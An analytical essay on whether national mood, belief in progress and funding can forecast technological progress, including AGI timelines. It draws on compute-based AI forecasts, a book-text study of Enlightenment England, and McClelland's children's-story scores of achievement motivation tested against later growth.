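# Can cultural and economic climate forecast the pace of technological progress?

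## The claim and how to test it

Technological forecasting means predicting when a machine or method will reach some level of performance, or what it will cost in a given year. A common method is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster measures how fast a technology has improved and assumes it will keep improving at that rate. People now make such forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as humans.

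One objection to trend extrapolation is that progress depends on people doing research and somebody paying them, and both depend on the state of their society. On this view, a forecaster should also consider whether a country is hopeful or gloomy, whether borrowing is cheap, and whether its institutions work. Others reply that these factors don't improve a forecast, because technical trends, above all the falling cost of computing, have continued through slumps and wars.

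### Terms and measures

Cultural climate means the attitudes widespread in a society at a given time, such as belief in progress, caution, or trust in science. Researchers measure it with opinion surveys and, for periods before surveys existed, by counting words in books.

National mood is a narrower concept, meaning how optimistic or pessimistic a country's people are about its future. One widely used American measure comes from the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers. *Information, Animal Spirits, and the Meaning of Innovations in Consumer Confidence* (Barsky and Sims, 2012) uses a survey question about whether the country will have mostly good times or widespread unemployment and depression over the next five years. The score is the percentage of hopeful answers minus the percentage of gloomy ones, plus 100. Gallup instead asks whether people are satisfied with the way things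 are going in the United States. Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government* puts satisfaction in early 2026 at 34 percent overall and 3 percent among Democrats. Answers shift with the party that holds the White House, so these measures partly reflect party loyalty.

For earlier centuries, *Historical analysis of national subjective wellbeing using millions of digitized books* (2019) offers a mood index that goes back 200 years. It scores a core set of 1,000 words by how pleasant people find them, then averages the scores according to how often the words appear in 8 million books. Words change their meaning, and dropping the words that change most only partly fixes this. *Measuring national mood with music* proposes scoring the sound of hit songs instead, and finds that the most popular song of each year outperforms the millions of books. This is a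 reason to be cautious about small movements in the book index.

Economic climate covers general conditions such as growth, slump, interest rates and the supply of investment, most of which appear in official statistics. A funding shift is a large change in what governments, firms or investors spend on one field of research. It doesn't always follow the economic climate, since a field can lose funding in a boom or keep it in a slump. The usual measures of a funding shift are research budgets and private investment, and in AI also spending on compute, the computing power that developers buy to build and test their systems.

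The pace of progress is the rate at which a stated measure of technology improves, and the choice of measure matters a lot. Unit cost is the easiest to compare. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected costs for 53 technologies and found that the cost of solar modules had fallen about 10 percent a year since 1980, while the cost of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years. Other researchers count patents or use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. For AI, a common measure is the time horizon from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes on half its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

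### The causal chain

The argument for watching the cultural and economic climate is that changes in it affect how many people work on a technology and how much money it gets, which in turn affect the pace of progress. According to this argument, a forecaster who tracks the climate can predict when the technology will arrive more accurately than one who only extends the trend.

*Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around October 2021, sets out the full argument. (A steelman is the strongest case one can build for a view.) According to the post, progress happens only where dedicated people with enough free time work on a problem, and it is faster when there are more of them. The post adds that most past progress towards AGI came from the United States and Britain, and that both countries appear to be in decline for reasons too deep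 to fix soon. This decline could shrink the supply of researchers. If progress depends on society in this way, small changes can cause long delays. For example, halving the money spent on AI might move AGI from 2030 to 2060.

The post's author does not believe this, and opens by saying that AGI is almost inevitable and will arrive within a decade or two. In the comments, the author explains that the arguments were an attempt to simulate a well-informed critic, and doubts that the West is declining at all. But some people do accept the middle link. *Views on when AGI comes*, for instance, would lengthen an AGI forecast according to how many people do original AI research.

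The post includes no calculation for its thirty-year delay. In 2021, the year 2030 was nine years away. If halving the money halved the speed, those nine years would become eighteen and the date would move to 2039. For the date to move to 2060, the speed would have to fall to less than a quarter of its original level.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do give their working. Compute has two uses in their model: it trains the AI system, and it runs the experiments from which better algorithms come. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive a proportion:

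growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute

where *c* is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. As a check they compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and a single slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation. That is a decent fit, but it comes from thirty data points, with some levelling off at the top, and they don't treat it as decisive.

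The equation implies that a one-time cut in compute delays progress far less than a lasting fall in compute's growth rate. If a developer loses half its compute once and growth then resumes at the old rate, the delay is the time compute takes to double, which is well under a year on the OpenAI figures in the paper. OpenAI's spending projections imply slower growth in compute from about 2028, and on that path AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. A thirty-year delay would require a decline that holds growth down for decades.

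There are two reasons to be careful with this model. Its basic form includes compute but not researchers, whereas the LessWrong argument is mainly about researchers. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up their own improvement without more hardware. The METR researchers thought that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat, but that developers would partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms.

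### Disagreements about history

If the chain holds, people who disagree about the date of AGI may really be disagreeing about society. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue something close to this in *Making AI Inevitable*. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that technical facts do not settle the debate and that the camps are divided by their answers to three questions: whether intelligence can exist, and be recognised, outside biology; over what span of time it makes sense to forecast technology; and whether innovation will accelerate, keep a steady rate or stall. They describe the third as a race between new ideas and new bottlenecks, which leads to runaway growth if the ideas multiply faster and stagnation if the bottlenecks do.

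Their best examples are two past forecasts. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams based a general law of acceleration on the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later Theodore Modis, who believes that growth under competition always flattens into an S-curve, fitted such a curve to early data on internet use and expected use to level off at around 72 percent. In the United States it is now about 92 percent and still rising. Both men had data, but their forecasts came largely from their prior ideas about the shape that history takes.

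Fisher and Severini rely on the writings of prominent people. These show that views of history influence AGI forecasts, but not how much they matter compared with technical evidence. Fisher and Severini also go too far in claiming that none of the three questions can be settled by scientific proof. Modis's forecast, for example, was specific enough to turn out wrong, and anyone can check forecasts of that kind against what happened.

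Fisher and Severini's thesis is mostly about forecasts, and a pessimistic age could produce pessimistic forecasts without slowing research. But in one passage they describe belief affecting the technology. Firms and states that think AGI is inevitable race to build it first, and if it does become inevitable, they write, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is the LessWrong chain starting from confidence instead of pessimism. Confidence brings in money, and the money brings the technology forward.

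### Causing, explaining and forecasting

People often confuse three questions: whether cultural and economic climate affects the pace of progress, whether it explains a change in pace afterwards, and whether anyone could have used it to predict the change. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. For example, a war can stop a research programme, but this doesn't help a forecaster if nobody foresaw the war. Explaining a change afterwards is easiest, because most decades contain some gloom and some disappointing technology, and a writer who knows the outcome can always link the two.

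Climate can also forecast without causing anything. Barsky and Sims studied movements in the five-year Michigan question from 1960 to 2008 that earlier data gave no reason to expect. After a typical upward surprise, output was almost unchanged at first but about 0.6 percent higher than otherwise expected ten years later. Barsky and Sims fitted a model of the American economy to the data and concluded that consumers had picked up scattered news of coming productivity gains, and that their optimism itself had almost no effect on output. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *News or Animal Spirits?*, extended the data to 2019 and largely agree. They estimate that news accounts for 81 percent of the unforeseen variation in output five years ahead, and that mood swings with no basis in news account for almost none.

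Neither result can settle the matter for technology, because in both models mood cannot affect productivity. If optimism led firms to hire more researchers, and productivity rose some years later as a result, the whole episode would count as news in both models.

Climate and technical progress can be strongly correlated even if climate has no effect on progress. Progress may instead change the climate (reverse causation), as when a run of useful inventions makes people hopeful and investors more willing to invest. Or a third factor may affect both (a common cause), as a war might by making people pessimistic and pulling scientists off civilian work.

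Even a true cause can make a forecast worse. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses a standard formula to show why:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

No model can remove the noise from a forecast's error. Bias comes from getting the causes wrong, and estimation variance comes from having limited data to measure their effects. Adding a real cause to a model can reduce bias, but the forecaster must then estimate its effect, and on a short record the extra variance can outweigh the reduction in bias. Records of technology are short, and many of the cost series that Farmer and Lafond used have only 15 or 20 points. Researchers also seldom test how well their models predict. Shmueli cites a survey of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals. It found 52 that made predictive claims from data, and only seven of those built or tested a predictive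 model properly.

### Four tests

A climate indicator is of use to a forecaster if it meets four conditions.

1. People can measure it at the time, before the technology has moved.
2. It moves before the technology does.
3. It improves on trend extrapolation in an out-of-sample test, that is, on data that nobody used to find the rule.
4. Its own future is foreseeable as far ahead as the forecast reaches.

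It is hard to measure the cultural and economic climate accurately in time to make a forecast. The Michigan survey moved from telephone to web in April 2024, and the Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) estimates that the survey's index has since come to read 25 to 30 points too low. Much of the apparent collapse in mood was therefore an artefact of the survey. Other measures are available only in hindsight. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) counts an old book title as innovative if it resembles later works in its field and not earlier ones. That is a sensible way to measure past innovation, but nobody can compute it until the later works exist.

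Other candidates are poor early warnings because they trail the economy. *Books Average Previous Decade of Economic Misery*, a study of emotion words in books from 1900 to 2000, found that the misery in books follows the average economic misery of about the previous ten years.

The comparison with trend extrapolation needs a benchmark, and Farmer and Lafond supply one. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

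*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the log cost, μ its average yearly change and *n* a random shock. A forecast adds μ to today's log cost for every year ahead. Farmer and Lafond made such forecasts from past dates for all 53 technologies and compared them with what happened. The long-term trends were consistent enough to forecast from without knowing the particulars of each technology, though the error margins widen further ahead. They expected that data on research spending, production or patents would improve their method. This gives some reason to test the funding part of the chain, but not yet the part about mood.

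An indicator can match progress perfectly and still add nothing to a forecast. Suppose the price of a device falls by 20 percent a year while an index of public optimism rises by two points a year.

| Year | Optimism index | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $100 |
| 2 | 52 | $80 |
| 3 | 54 | $64 |
| 4 | 56 | $51 |
| 5 | 58 | $41 |
| 6 | 54 | $34 |

Over the first five years, the correlation between the index and the logarithm of the price is exactly −1. Extrapolating the price trend gives $33 for year 6. If optimism had risen to 60 as usual, a forecast based on the index would also have been $33, and the index would have added nothing. Instead, optimism drops to 54. The price was $64 the last time optimism was at that level, so the index-based forecast is $64. The actual price is $34, which means the trend forecast is off by $1 and the index-based forecast by $30.

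A defender might say that mood should change how fast the price falls rather than the price itself. The first five years can't test this, because the price fell by 20 percent in each of them. Only a sharp turn in the climate can separate the two forecasts, so slumps, wars and funding crashes are better evidence than long periods in which everything rises together.

Existing indicators have had difficulty passing this test even for household spending, which should be easier to forecast from consumers' mood than chip design is. The Chicago Fed economists forecast the growth of American household spending six months ahead, using only the figures available at the time. For most of the period since 2022, adding consumer sentiment did not make the forecasts more accurate than a benchmark based on past spending, income, share prices and bond yields, although a corrected version of the sentiment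 index has done better since late 2025.

The last condition matters most for distant dates. If mood leads technology by three years, today's mood helps with a forecast three years out, but a forecast twenty years out requires knowing the mood seventeen years from now. Whitfill and colleagues deal with this by using OpenAI's spending plans, which run to 2030, and assuming a constant growth rate after that. In their data series, OpenAI's research compute grows exponentially from 2018 to 2025. Before they compiled it, a commenter on the *Steelman arguments* post, who took fifty years or more as the default for AGI, wrote that the money going into AI had "pretty much flattened off since GPT-3", OpenAI's 2020 language model.

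## Belief in progress in English books before the Industrial Revolution

Between about 1760 and 1850, British manufacturers replaced hand tools with machines and came to rely on steam power. Historians still argue about why, but one leading explanation is cultural. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, holds that people's beliefs about knowledge changed first and that the machines followed. If he is right, someone tracking those beliefs might have predicted the Industrial Revolution.

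Knowledge Problem's *Ideas, Progress, and Economic Growth*, by a former student of Mokyr's, summarises Mokyr's book *A Culture of Growth* (2016). In the 17th century, followers of Francis Bacon took up the idea that studying nature could improve human life. Scholars across Europe wrote to one another and earned their reputations by sharing what they found. Many people in Britain could read, so the new knowledge also reached farmers, artisans and tinkerers, who used it to improve their tools and later to invent new ones. The ideas were shared across Europe, but Mokyr thinks Britain industrialised first because it also had many skilled craftsmen who could apply them.

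Mokyr's evidence comes mostly from the writings of leading thinkers, so it doesn't show whether craftsmen ever encountered their ideas. A historian can also always find quotations that fit an argument. Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, therefore tested Mokyr's argument on 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900.

### Scoring the books

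A May 2024 draft by Almelhem and colleagues, based on a smaller set of 173,031 volumes from the digital library HathiTrust, explains the method.

1. They reduced each book to a list of its words and how often each one occurs, ignoring word order.
2. They ran a topic model, a statistical program that groups words which tend to occur in the same books. It produced 60 topics. One contains water, iron, engine, pressure and steam, and another contains God, Christ, faith and sin.
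3. They chose three topics to define each of three kinds of language: science, religion and political economy (law, government and trade).
4. They rated every topic by how often it shared a book with those nine, using books from within ten years either side of a given date.
5. They combined the ratings into three shares for each book. The share for science is

science share of a book = Σ (weight of topic *t* in the book × scientific rating of topic *t* at that date)

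with the sum running over all 60 topics. The shares for science, religion and political economy add up to 1. For example, Martin Clare's *The Motion of Fluids* (1735), a guide to pumps, siphons and engines for readers without much education, came out as 43.7 percent science, 28.6 percent political economy and 27.7 percent religion.

The progress score is a simpler measure, the fraction of a book's words that appear on a list of seven: progress, advance, improvement, rise, stride, amelioration and betterment. A 50,000-word book in which they appear 100 times would score 0.2 percent. The researchers took the list from a modern thesaurus, then removed words with confusing second meanings and words with no recorded use before 1643, the year of Newton's birth.

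The list has only seven words, and some are ambiguous. Water rises in a pump, prices rise in a market, and merchants advance money, so a book about pumps or trade could score well without expressing a belief in progress. As a check, Almelhem and colleagues built a second list from a 1708 dictionary. This list leaves out "rise" and "improvement" but keeps "advance". The results were similar, which removes part of this concern.

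They also gave each book an industrial score by counting words such as crane, rope, coal and iron, taken from the indexes of a five-volume handbook of machinery published between 1877 and 1903. Words that appear more often in the indexes got more weight.

### Three findings

The first finding is that the languages of science and religion separated. According to the May 2024 draft, books written mainly in the language of science used about 40 percent scientific and 40 percent religious language around 1700. By 1850, they used over 60 percent scientific and about 10 percent religious language.

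Some of this may be a change in English rather than in belief. One of the three topics that define religion in the draft mixes "religion" and "virtue" with "hath", "doth", "shew" and "fame". "Fame" is probably a scanning error for "same", which printers once set with a long s that looks like an f. Such forms disappeared from print regardless of authors' religious beliefs. This might also explain why Newton's *Principia*, which is largely geometry, scored as the most religious of 16 famous works that Almelhem and colleagues placed on their scale. They attribute the result to Newton's piety.

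Books that mixed science with political economy became more progress-oriented during the 18th century. Their progress scores were the highest of any group by mid-century and levelled off after 1800. Books in purely scientific language stayed neutral or below average. This second finding bears more directly on Mokyr's argument than the first. The researchers take it as support for him because the mixed books addressed a broad, practical audience and not only scholars.

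Third, industrial vocabulary strengthened the pattern. Among books that mixed science and political economy, those with no industrial words had below-average progress scores until the mid-18th century, while those with industrial scores in the top tenth had above-average progress scores throughout.

These tendencies have many exceptions. In a January 2024 draft by Almelhem and colleagues, a book's mix of languages and its period accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in progress scores, and adding the industrial score raised this to 19 percent.

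The same draft also checks whether writers had simply become more cheerful, by scoring the books for words such as hopeful, merry and confident. The pattern was nearly the reverse of the one for progress. Books between science and political economy used the language of progress most but were among the least optimistic in tone. Belief in progress is therefore distinct from national mood, and a mood index for 18th-century England could have given the wrong forecast.

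### Dates that moved

The order of events matters most for a claim that culture came first, and the dates have changed between versions of the study. In the version released in December 2023, Almelhem and colleagues dated both the separation of science from religion and the shift of industrial books toward progress to the 17th century. In the published article, they dated both to the 18th. The table gives the dates from each version's summary, including slides they presented in March 2024.

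| Version | Works | Science and religion separate | Industrial works turn to progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 173,031 | 17th century | 17th century |
| March 2024 (slides) | 173,031 | 18th century | mid-18th century |
| May 2024 | 173,031 | late 17th century | 17th century |
| 2026 (published) | 264,443 | mid-18th century | 18th century |

The extra books cannot be the whole reason, since the slides already gave 18th-century dates for the original 173,031. The abstract of the May 2024 draft dates industrial works' turn to progress to the 17th century, while its introduction dates it to the 18th. Because a gradual change has no obvious starting point, careful people can look at the same graph and date its start many decades apart.

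The later date is more believable. Grajzl and Murrell (2024), in *Macroscope of English print culture*, note that the HathiTrust collection is very limited before 1700. Their own work covers 57,863 texts from 1530 to 1700 and, according to Almelhem and colleagues, shows no sign of scientific language becoming secular in that period. The 17th-century date still circulates, however. Marginal Revolution's *Enlightenment ideas and the belief in progress* (2025) quoted it in November 2025, when the article was about to appear in its final form.

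The change in language came about a hundred years before the spinning jenny and James Watt's improved steam engine, both from the 1760s, if it is dated to the 17th century, but only a decade or two before them if it is dated to the mid-18th. The later date makes reverse causation much harder to rule out, since authors may have written about improvement because they could see some. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines had been pumping water out of mines since 1712, so Clare was writing about engines that already worked.

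This clearly happened later. Many of the books that scored highest for both industry and progress were about railways, including an 1831 report by the engineer George Stephenson on the benefits of a proposed Irish line. Almelhem and colleagues warn that their regressions don't show causation, which could run in reverse.

The dates for economic growth are uncertain too. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that English productivity did not grow before 1600 and has grown since. That start date is about 150 years before the published date for the change in language. The working-paper version puts growth at 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860, but a 2023 draft had growth speeding up from about 1770.

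Belief in progress thus came well after growth began. It preceded the speedup in growth by roughly half a century on the latest dates, but by only about twenty years on the 2023 dates. The evidence is consistent with culture helping to speed up growth that was already under way, but not with culture starting it.

### Spain and the present-day West

John Burn-Murdoch, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, extended the argument to other countries in January 2024, when only early versions of the study were available. According to Knowledge Problem, he used Google's Ngram tool, which counts words in scanned books, to compare the use of progress-related words in English and Spanish since 1600. Their use diverged much as the two economies did, and in both cases it changed before national income did.

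Burn-Murdoch then applied the method to recent Western books. Since the 1960s, words about progress, improvement and the future have become about 25 percent less frequent, while words about threats, risks and worries have become several times more common. Economic growth slowed over the same period, and he warned that the West had moved towards a culture of "caution, worry and risk-aversion" that threatens its prosperity.

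The comparison with Spain is valuable because it adds a second country whose economy fell behind. Two countries are still a very small sample, though, and Britain and Spain differed in many other ways. The evidence from modern books is weaker. The word "risk" may have become more common because more books were published on medicine, insurance and finance, where it is a technical term. Progress words also declined over the same decades that growth slowed, so the overlap cannot show which came first. Slower growth could have caused the decline by giving authors less progress to write about. Burn-Murdoch gave a direction but no date or amount, so nobody can check his warning as they could a forecast.

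### Wages, coal and periods that don't fit

The economic historian Robert Allen explains the Industrial Revolution without appealing to any change in belief. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that British wages were high by international standards and British coal was cheap. A machine that replaced workers and burned coal therefore saved money in Britain but might have lost money in France, where labour cost less and fuel cost more. This gave inventors a stronger financial reason to develop such machines in Britain.

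The book study cannot show whether Allen or Mokyr is right, because its regressions compare kinds of language and contain no wages or coal prices. The two accounts are also compatible, since prices can explain why a mill owner would want a machine and culture why so many people thought they could build one. Jared Rubin, one of the study's four authors, accepts in a Hoover Institution brief that culture was one part of a package that included institutional, commercial, political and demographic changes.

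Allen's factors have a practical advantage for a forecaster, because merchants and employers knew at the time what labour and coal cost. But British wages were high and coal was cheap long before the spinning jenny, so these factors are better at explaining why industrialisation began in Britain than why it began in the 1760s.

Another objection is that belief in progress often doesn't coincide with rapid growth. Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, argues that people lost faith in progress after the world wars of the 20th century and need to recover it, because "above all, progress requires that we believe in it." One reader replied that Crawford's own history is evidence against this. People believed in progress during the Enlightenment, but growth was far slower then than in later periods. Crawford describes a stark change in sentiment after the First World War,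 yet Western economies and technology advanced strongly in the 1920s. The years from 1947 to 1973, after an even worse war, were among the best for growth in Western history. The reader concluded that belief in progress is mainly a result of progress.

Crawford's side can reasonably answer that beliefs act slowly. A generation that loses faith in progress may pass restrictive laws, or raise children who don't want to be engineers, and the effects would appear decades later. The same reader allowed that pessimism could do harm through government policy. But nobody has specified how long the delay should be, so writers on modern stagnation can blame almost any earlier period of gloom.

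### Forecasting from 1700 and 1750

A well-read Londoner in 1700 would have found no reason in books to expect the pace of technological progress to change. By the published dates, science had not yet begun to separate from religion, and industrial books had not yet turned towards progress. Extending the existing trend of 2 percent productivity growth per decade would have given a forecast of about 22 percent growth over the next hundred years. According to Bouscasse and colleagues' latest figures, that forecast would have been right.

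By 1750 English books were expressing more belief in progress, and a reader who shared Mokyr's theory might have predicted faster growth. That prediction would have looked wrong for the next fifty years, because productivity kept growing at 2 percent per decade. Between 1810 and 1860, however, it grew by about 28 percent, compared with about 10 percent if the earlier trend had continued. These figures cover the whole economy and hide much faster gains in a few industries, above all cotton. The reader would have correctly predicted the acceleration, which a forecaster extrapolating the earlier trend would have missed. But nothing in the books indicated that it would take sixty years to arrive or how large it would be, and their progress scores levelled off after 1800, just before growth sped up.

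Even this overstates what a reader in 1750 could have known, because much of the evidence did not exist yet. The topics come from books printed up to 1900, and the industrial vocabulary comes from a handbook whose first volume appeared in 1877. Someone with the 1708 dictionary could have counted progress words by hand in a few hundred books, but would have had no reason to single out those that mixed science with political economy. Nobody was measuring productivity in 1750, so the trend forecast also depends on hindsight.

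Belief in progress comes closest to meeting the last of the four conditions for a useful indicator, that its own future is foreseeable. It changed over generations, so a reader in 1750 could reasonably have expected it to last. It largely fails the first condition because the measure depends on later books. Whether it changed before technology did depends on which draft and which machine one picks.

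Nobody has yet properly tested Mokyr's theory out of sample. He developed it knowing that Britain had industrialised, and Almelhem and colleagues tested it on the same country and period. They suggest repeating the test on Dutch books, where the language of progress should also have risen, and on Spanish ones, where it perhaps should not have. To test forecasting, researchers would also have to fix scores for many countries in advance and compare them with growth figures that come in afterwards. The psychologist David McClelland tried something close to this in the mid-20th century, using children's stories.

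## McClelland's forecast of economic growth from children's stories

McClelland built on the sociologist Max Weber's argument that the Protestant Reformation gave people a new attitude to work, which then helped capitalism to grow. He suspected that the same pattern held generally, and that in any society where many people care about doing things well, more people will go into business and the economy will grow faster. If so, the attitude should appear in a country's stories before the growth appears in its statistics. In *The Achieving Society*, McClelland (1961) tested the idea on tribal folk tales, Greek vases and Peruvian funeral urns, but his main evidence came from the books used to teach children to read.

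He called the attitude "need for achievement", meaning the desire to do something better, faster or with less effort. Critics kept mistaking it for general ambition, and he later wished he had called it something like the need for efficiency.

### Scoring the stories

Psychologists already measured this motive in individuals by showing them a picture, asking for a story about it and counting certain ideas in the story. McClelland counted the same ideas in school readers for the second to fourth grades. Nearly all the children in a country used the same few books, and he could still find copies from a generation earlier.

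McClelland collected 21 stories per country, from 23 countries for the 1920s and 40 countries for the decade around 1950. His assistants picked the stories at random, usually from books in languages they couldn't read. After translation they replaced the names, so that every boy became Peter, Bob or John and every town became Big Town or Little Town. This made it hard for the scorers to tell which country a story came from. Two scorers working on the same stories agreed closely.

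Suppose a children's story is about a boy who wants to build the fastest model boat in his village. His first boat leaks, so he seals the hull with wax, wins the race and is delighted. The story gets 2 points for being about achievement and 1 more for each of five features: his wish, the obstacle, the successful remedy, his delight, and a plot centred on achievement. That makes a total of 7. A story about two girls sharing a cake would get 0. A country's score is the average over its 21 stories. For the 1920s, Belgium scored 1.00, the United States 1.90 and Ireland 3.19.

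The scoring is literal. In one folk tale of the Ashanti, a West African people, a spider uses cunning to beat an elephant in a butting contest. The tale doesn't count as achievement because it never mentions that the spider wants to win or enjoys winning. Moral content doesn't affect the score. Engeser, Hollricher and Baumann (2013), in *The Stories Children's Books Tell Us*, used a modern version of the method on German books and counted the phrase "nobody could tell a lie better and quicker than him" as achievement.

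It is less clear what a national score measures. McClelland compared the children's readers with stories written by students, in seven samples from six countries, and found no agreement (a correlation of −.10). Japan's readers scored low, for instance, while boys in Osaka scored high. He suggested that the readers reflect what a nation thinks about in public. In an introduction to the 1976 edition, he called the score an "ideological climate variable", which makes it a measure of cultural climate rather than personality.

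### Growth as a deviation from expectation

McClelland measured growth mainly by electricity output, because a kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere, whereas estimates of national income were rough and hard to compare. He also thought of growth as the production and use of modern technology, so his measure is closer to technical progress than most measures of growth. But it reflects the spread of known technology rather than invention. It also depends on which industries a country has. Norway produced about twice as much electricity per head as the United States in 1950, partly because it made so much aluminium and paper.

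Countries that already produced a lot of electricity tended to add the most. To correct for this, McClelland fitted a line through all the countries, in kilowatt-hours per head:

expected gain, 1929–1950 = 147 + 1.01 × output in 1929

A country's growth score is its actual gain minus its expected gain.

| Country | Output in 1929 | Actual gain | Expected gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 158 | 360 | 307 | +53 |
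| Austria | 380 | 520 | 531 | −11 |
| Portugal | 36 | 74 | 183 | −109 |

Austria gained the most electricity, but Denmark did best for a country with its starting level.

### The 1925 and 1950 scores

Across 22 countries, the scores from the 1920s readers correlated at .53 with growth in electricity from 1929 to 1950. The correlation with growth in national income was only .25, which could easily be chance. McClelland also checked for reverse causation by comparing the 1950 scores with growth over the previous two decades. The correlation with growth in electricity was .03, so past growth had apparently not raised the scores.

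The Second World War complicates the first result because low-scoring countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands were also among the worst damaged. Allowing for war damage reduces the correlation from .53 to .37. McClelland thought this correction was too large, because a country with a strong need for achievement would recover faster or might avoid the war altogether. But a stronger need for achievement could hardly have kept Germany from invading Belgium. He found no significant correlation for 1929 to 1939, a period that excludes the war, and blamed a few unusual cases, chiefly the United States in the Depression.

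In the second test, he compared the 1950 scores with growth in electricity from 1952 to 1958 and found a correlation of .43 across 39 countries. Of the 20 countries with the highest scores, 13 grew faster than expected, compared with 5 of the other 19. On this evidence, the story scores predicted growth much better than past performance did. Countries that had beaten expectation from 1929 to 1950 were barely more likely to beat it again in the 1950s (a correlation of .13).

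The improvement was still small in absolute terms. Output in 1952 alone accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in gains by 1958, largely because big countries add more power than small ones. The stories accounted for about 18 percent of the remaining variation.

McClelland had explanations for the countries that didn't fit his forecast. The Polish stories came from an ordinary children's book instead of a school reader, Argentina's readers glorified the dictator Juan Perón, and American managers ran much of Mexico's industry. Each explanation is plausible, but he looked for them only after seeing which forecasts had failed, and he didn't search as hard for reasons to discount the correct ones.

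### Growth after publication

Up to this point, McClelland had used growth figures that already existed, so he could choose his measures knowing the outcome. For example, he used output per head in the first test and total output in the second. If he had used output per head again, the difference between high and low scorers would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

McClelland published the scores for each country in 1961, before the growth of the 1960s and 1970s had happened, so nobody could make such choices about them afterward. Publishing scores in advance is rare in research on culture and progress, and it allows an out-of-sample test, which Mokyr's theory still lacks.

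The first extension of McClelland's study supported his forecast. The psychologist David Winter calculated growth in electricity from 1950 to 1967 for 40 countries and found a correlation of .39, which McClelland reported in his 1976 introduction. Only part of this evidence is new, because the period includes the years McClelland had already used.

*Cultural Values and Economic Growth* (Hanson, 2009) reports that the political scientists Jackman and Miller added McClelland's 1950 scores to a standard model of growth from 1960 to 1989, alongside economic factors such as starting income and schooling. They found that the scores had no significant effect, although only 15 countries had the necessary data. *Entrepreneurial Culture and Economic Growth* (Beugelsdijk and Smeets, 2008) also tested McClelland's thesis against generally accepted growth models and found no support for it.

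McClelland made one forecast with a target date that came true. He predicted that Japan, which was growing slightly slower than expected in the 1950s, would be growing faster than expected by about 1970, and Japan became one of the fastest-growing economies in the world. But he based this forecast on the high scores of the boys in Osaka. Japan's children's readers had one of the lower scores in the 1950 sample, so anyone following the published indicator would have predicted the opposite.

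### Why later tests found no link

Chance may explain part of the difference. With 39 countries, a measured correlation of .43 is compatible with a true value between about .13 and .66. Jackman and Miller had only 15 countries, and a test that small would fail to detect a true correlation of .43 more often than not.

The choice of measure also matters. McClelland warned that one large hydroelectric plant could distort a small country's electricity figures over as little as six years. *He Never Read von Mises* (Langbert, 2010) quotes a passage in which McClelland extends the electricity trends and projects that the Soviet Union would surpass the United States by 1990. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without having done so. The forecast did not use children's stories, so its failure counts against electricity as a measure of development and against simple trend extrapolation, but not against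 his theory of motivation.

A third possibility is that something else caused both the stories and the growth. A government determined to modernise might build power stations and also print schoolbooks about effort and success. McClelland admitted in 1976 that his failure to check for other causes was one of the book's biggest weaknesses. By then Kenneth Southwood had checked for them in a thesis on political violence, which covered 22 characteristics of each country in the 1950 sample. Open political competition had a correlation of −.57 with growth in electricity from 1954 to 1958, stronger than the correlation for the stories. Countries with single-party rule or restricted speech tended to grow faster, as one would expect if determined governments caused both the stories and the growth.

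Southwood's fuller analysis nevertheless favoured McClelland. When he entered the five best predictors together, need for achievement remained significant and political competition narrowly missed significance. Differences in schooling didn't explain the result, since the correlation was .49 among countries with more secondary education and .46 among those with less. But the *t* value for need for achievement was 2.13, barely above the usual threshold of about 2. Southwood also used growth from the same few years in which McClelland had found the link, so his analysis couldn't show whether it would last.

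The link may also have been real in 1950 and then weakened as attitudes changed, but chance and omitted causes seem more likely. The 1925 and 1950 scores have a correlation of only .26, so if changing attitudes weakened the link, the 1925 scores should have lost their value too. Yet their correlation with growth was still .50 when McClelland extended the period to 1957, after a depression and a world war, while the 1950 scores had no significant effect on growth from 1960 to 1989.

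A long-range forecast would also need to predict the attitudes themselves, and McClelland had no way to do this. After years of looking, he concluded that nobody had found external conditions that regularly produce a high need for achievement.

### Later surveys and school tests

Opinion surveys measured the same values more directly. *The effect of cultural values on economic development* (Granato, Inglehart and Leblang, 1996) used a 1990 survey of 25 countries that asked people which qualities matter. A country scored high if its people stressed thrift and determination over obedience and religious faith. The scores correlated at .66 with economic growth per head from 1960 to 1989, but that growth came before the survey.

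Hanson repeated the comparison using growth from 1991 to 2008. The correlation fell to .23, and without China it was −.14. He also found no relationship in a larger sample of 42 countries. Values that correlate with past growth but not later growth look more like a result of growth than a cause, as Jackman and Miller had suspected. McClelland found the reverse in his schoolbooks, which is a reason to doubt that they measure the same thing as the survey.

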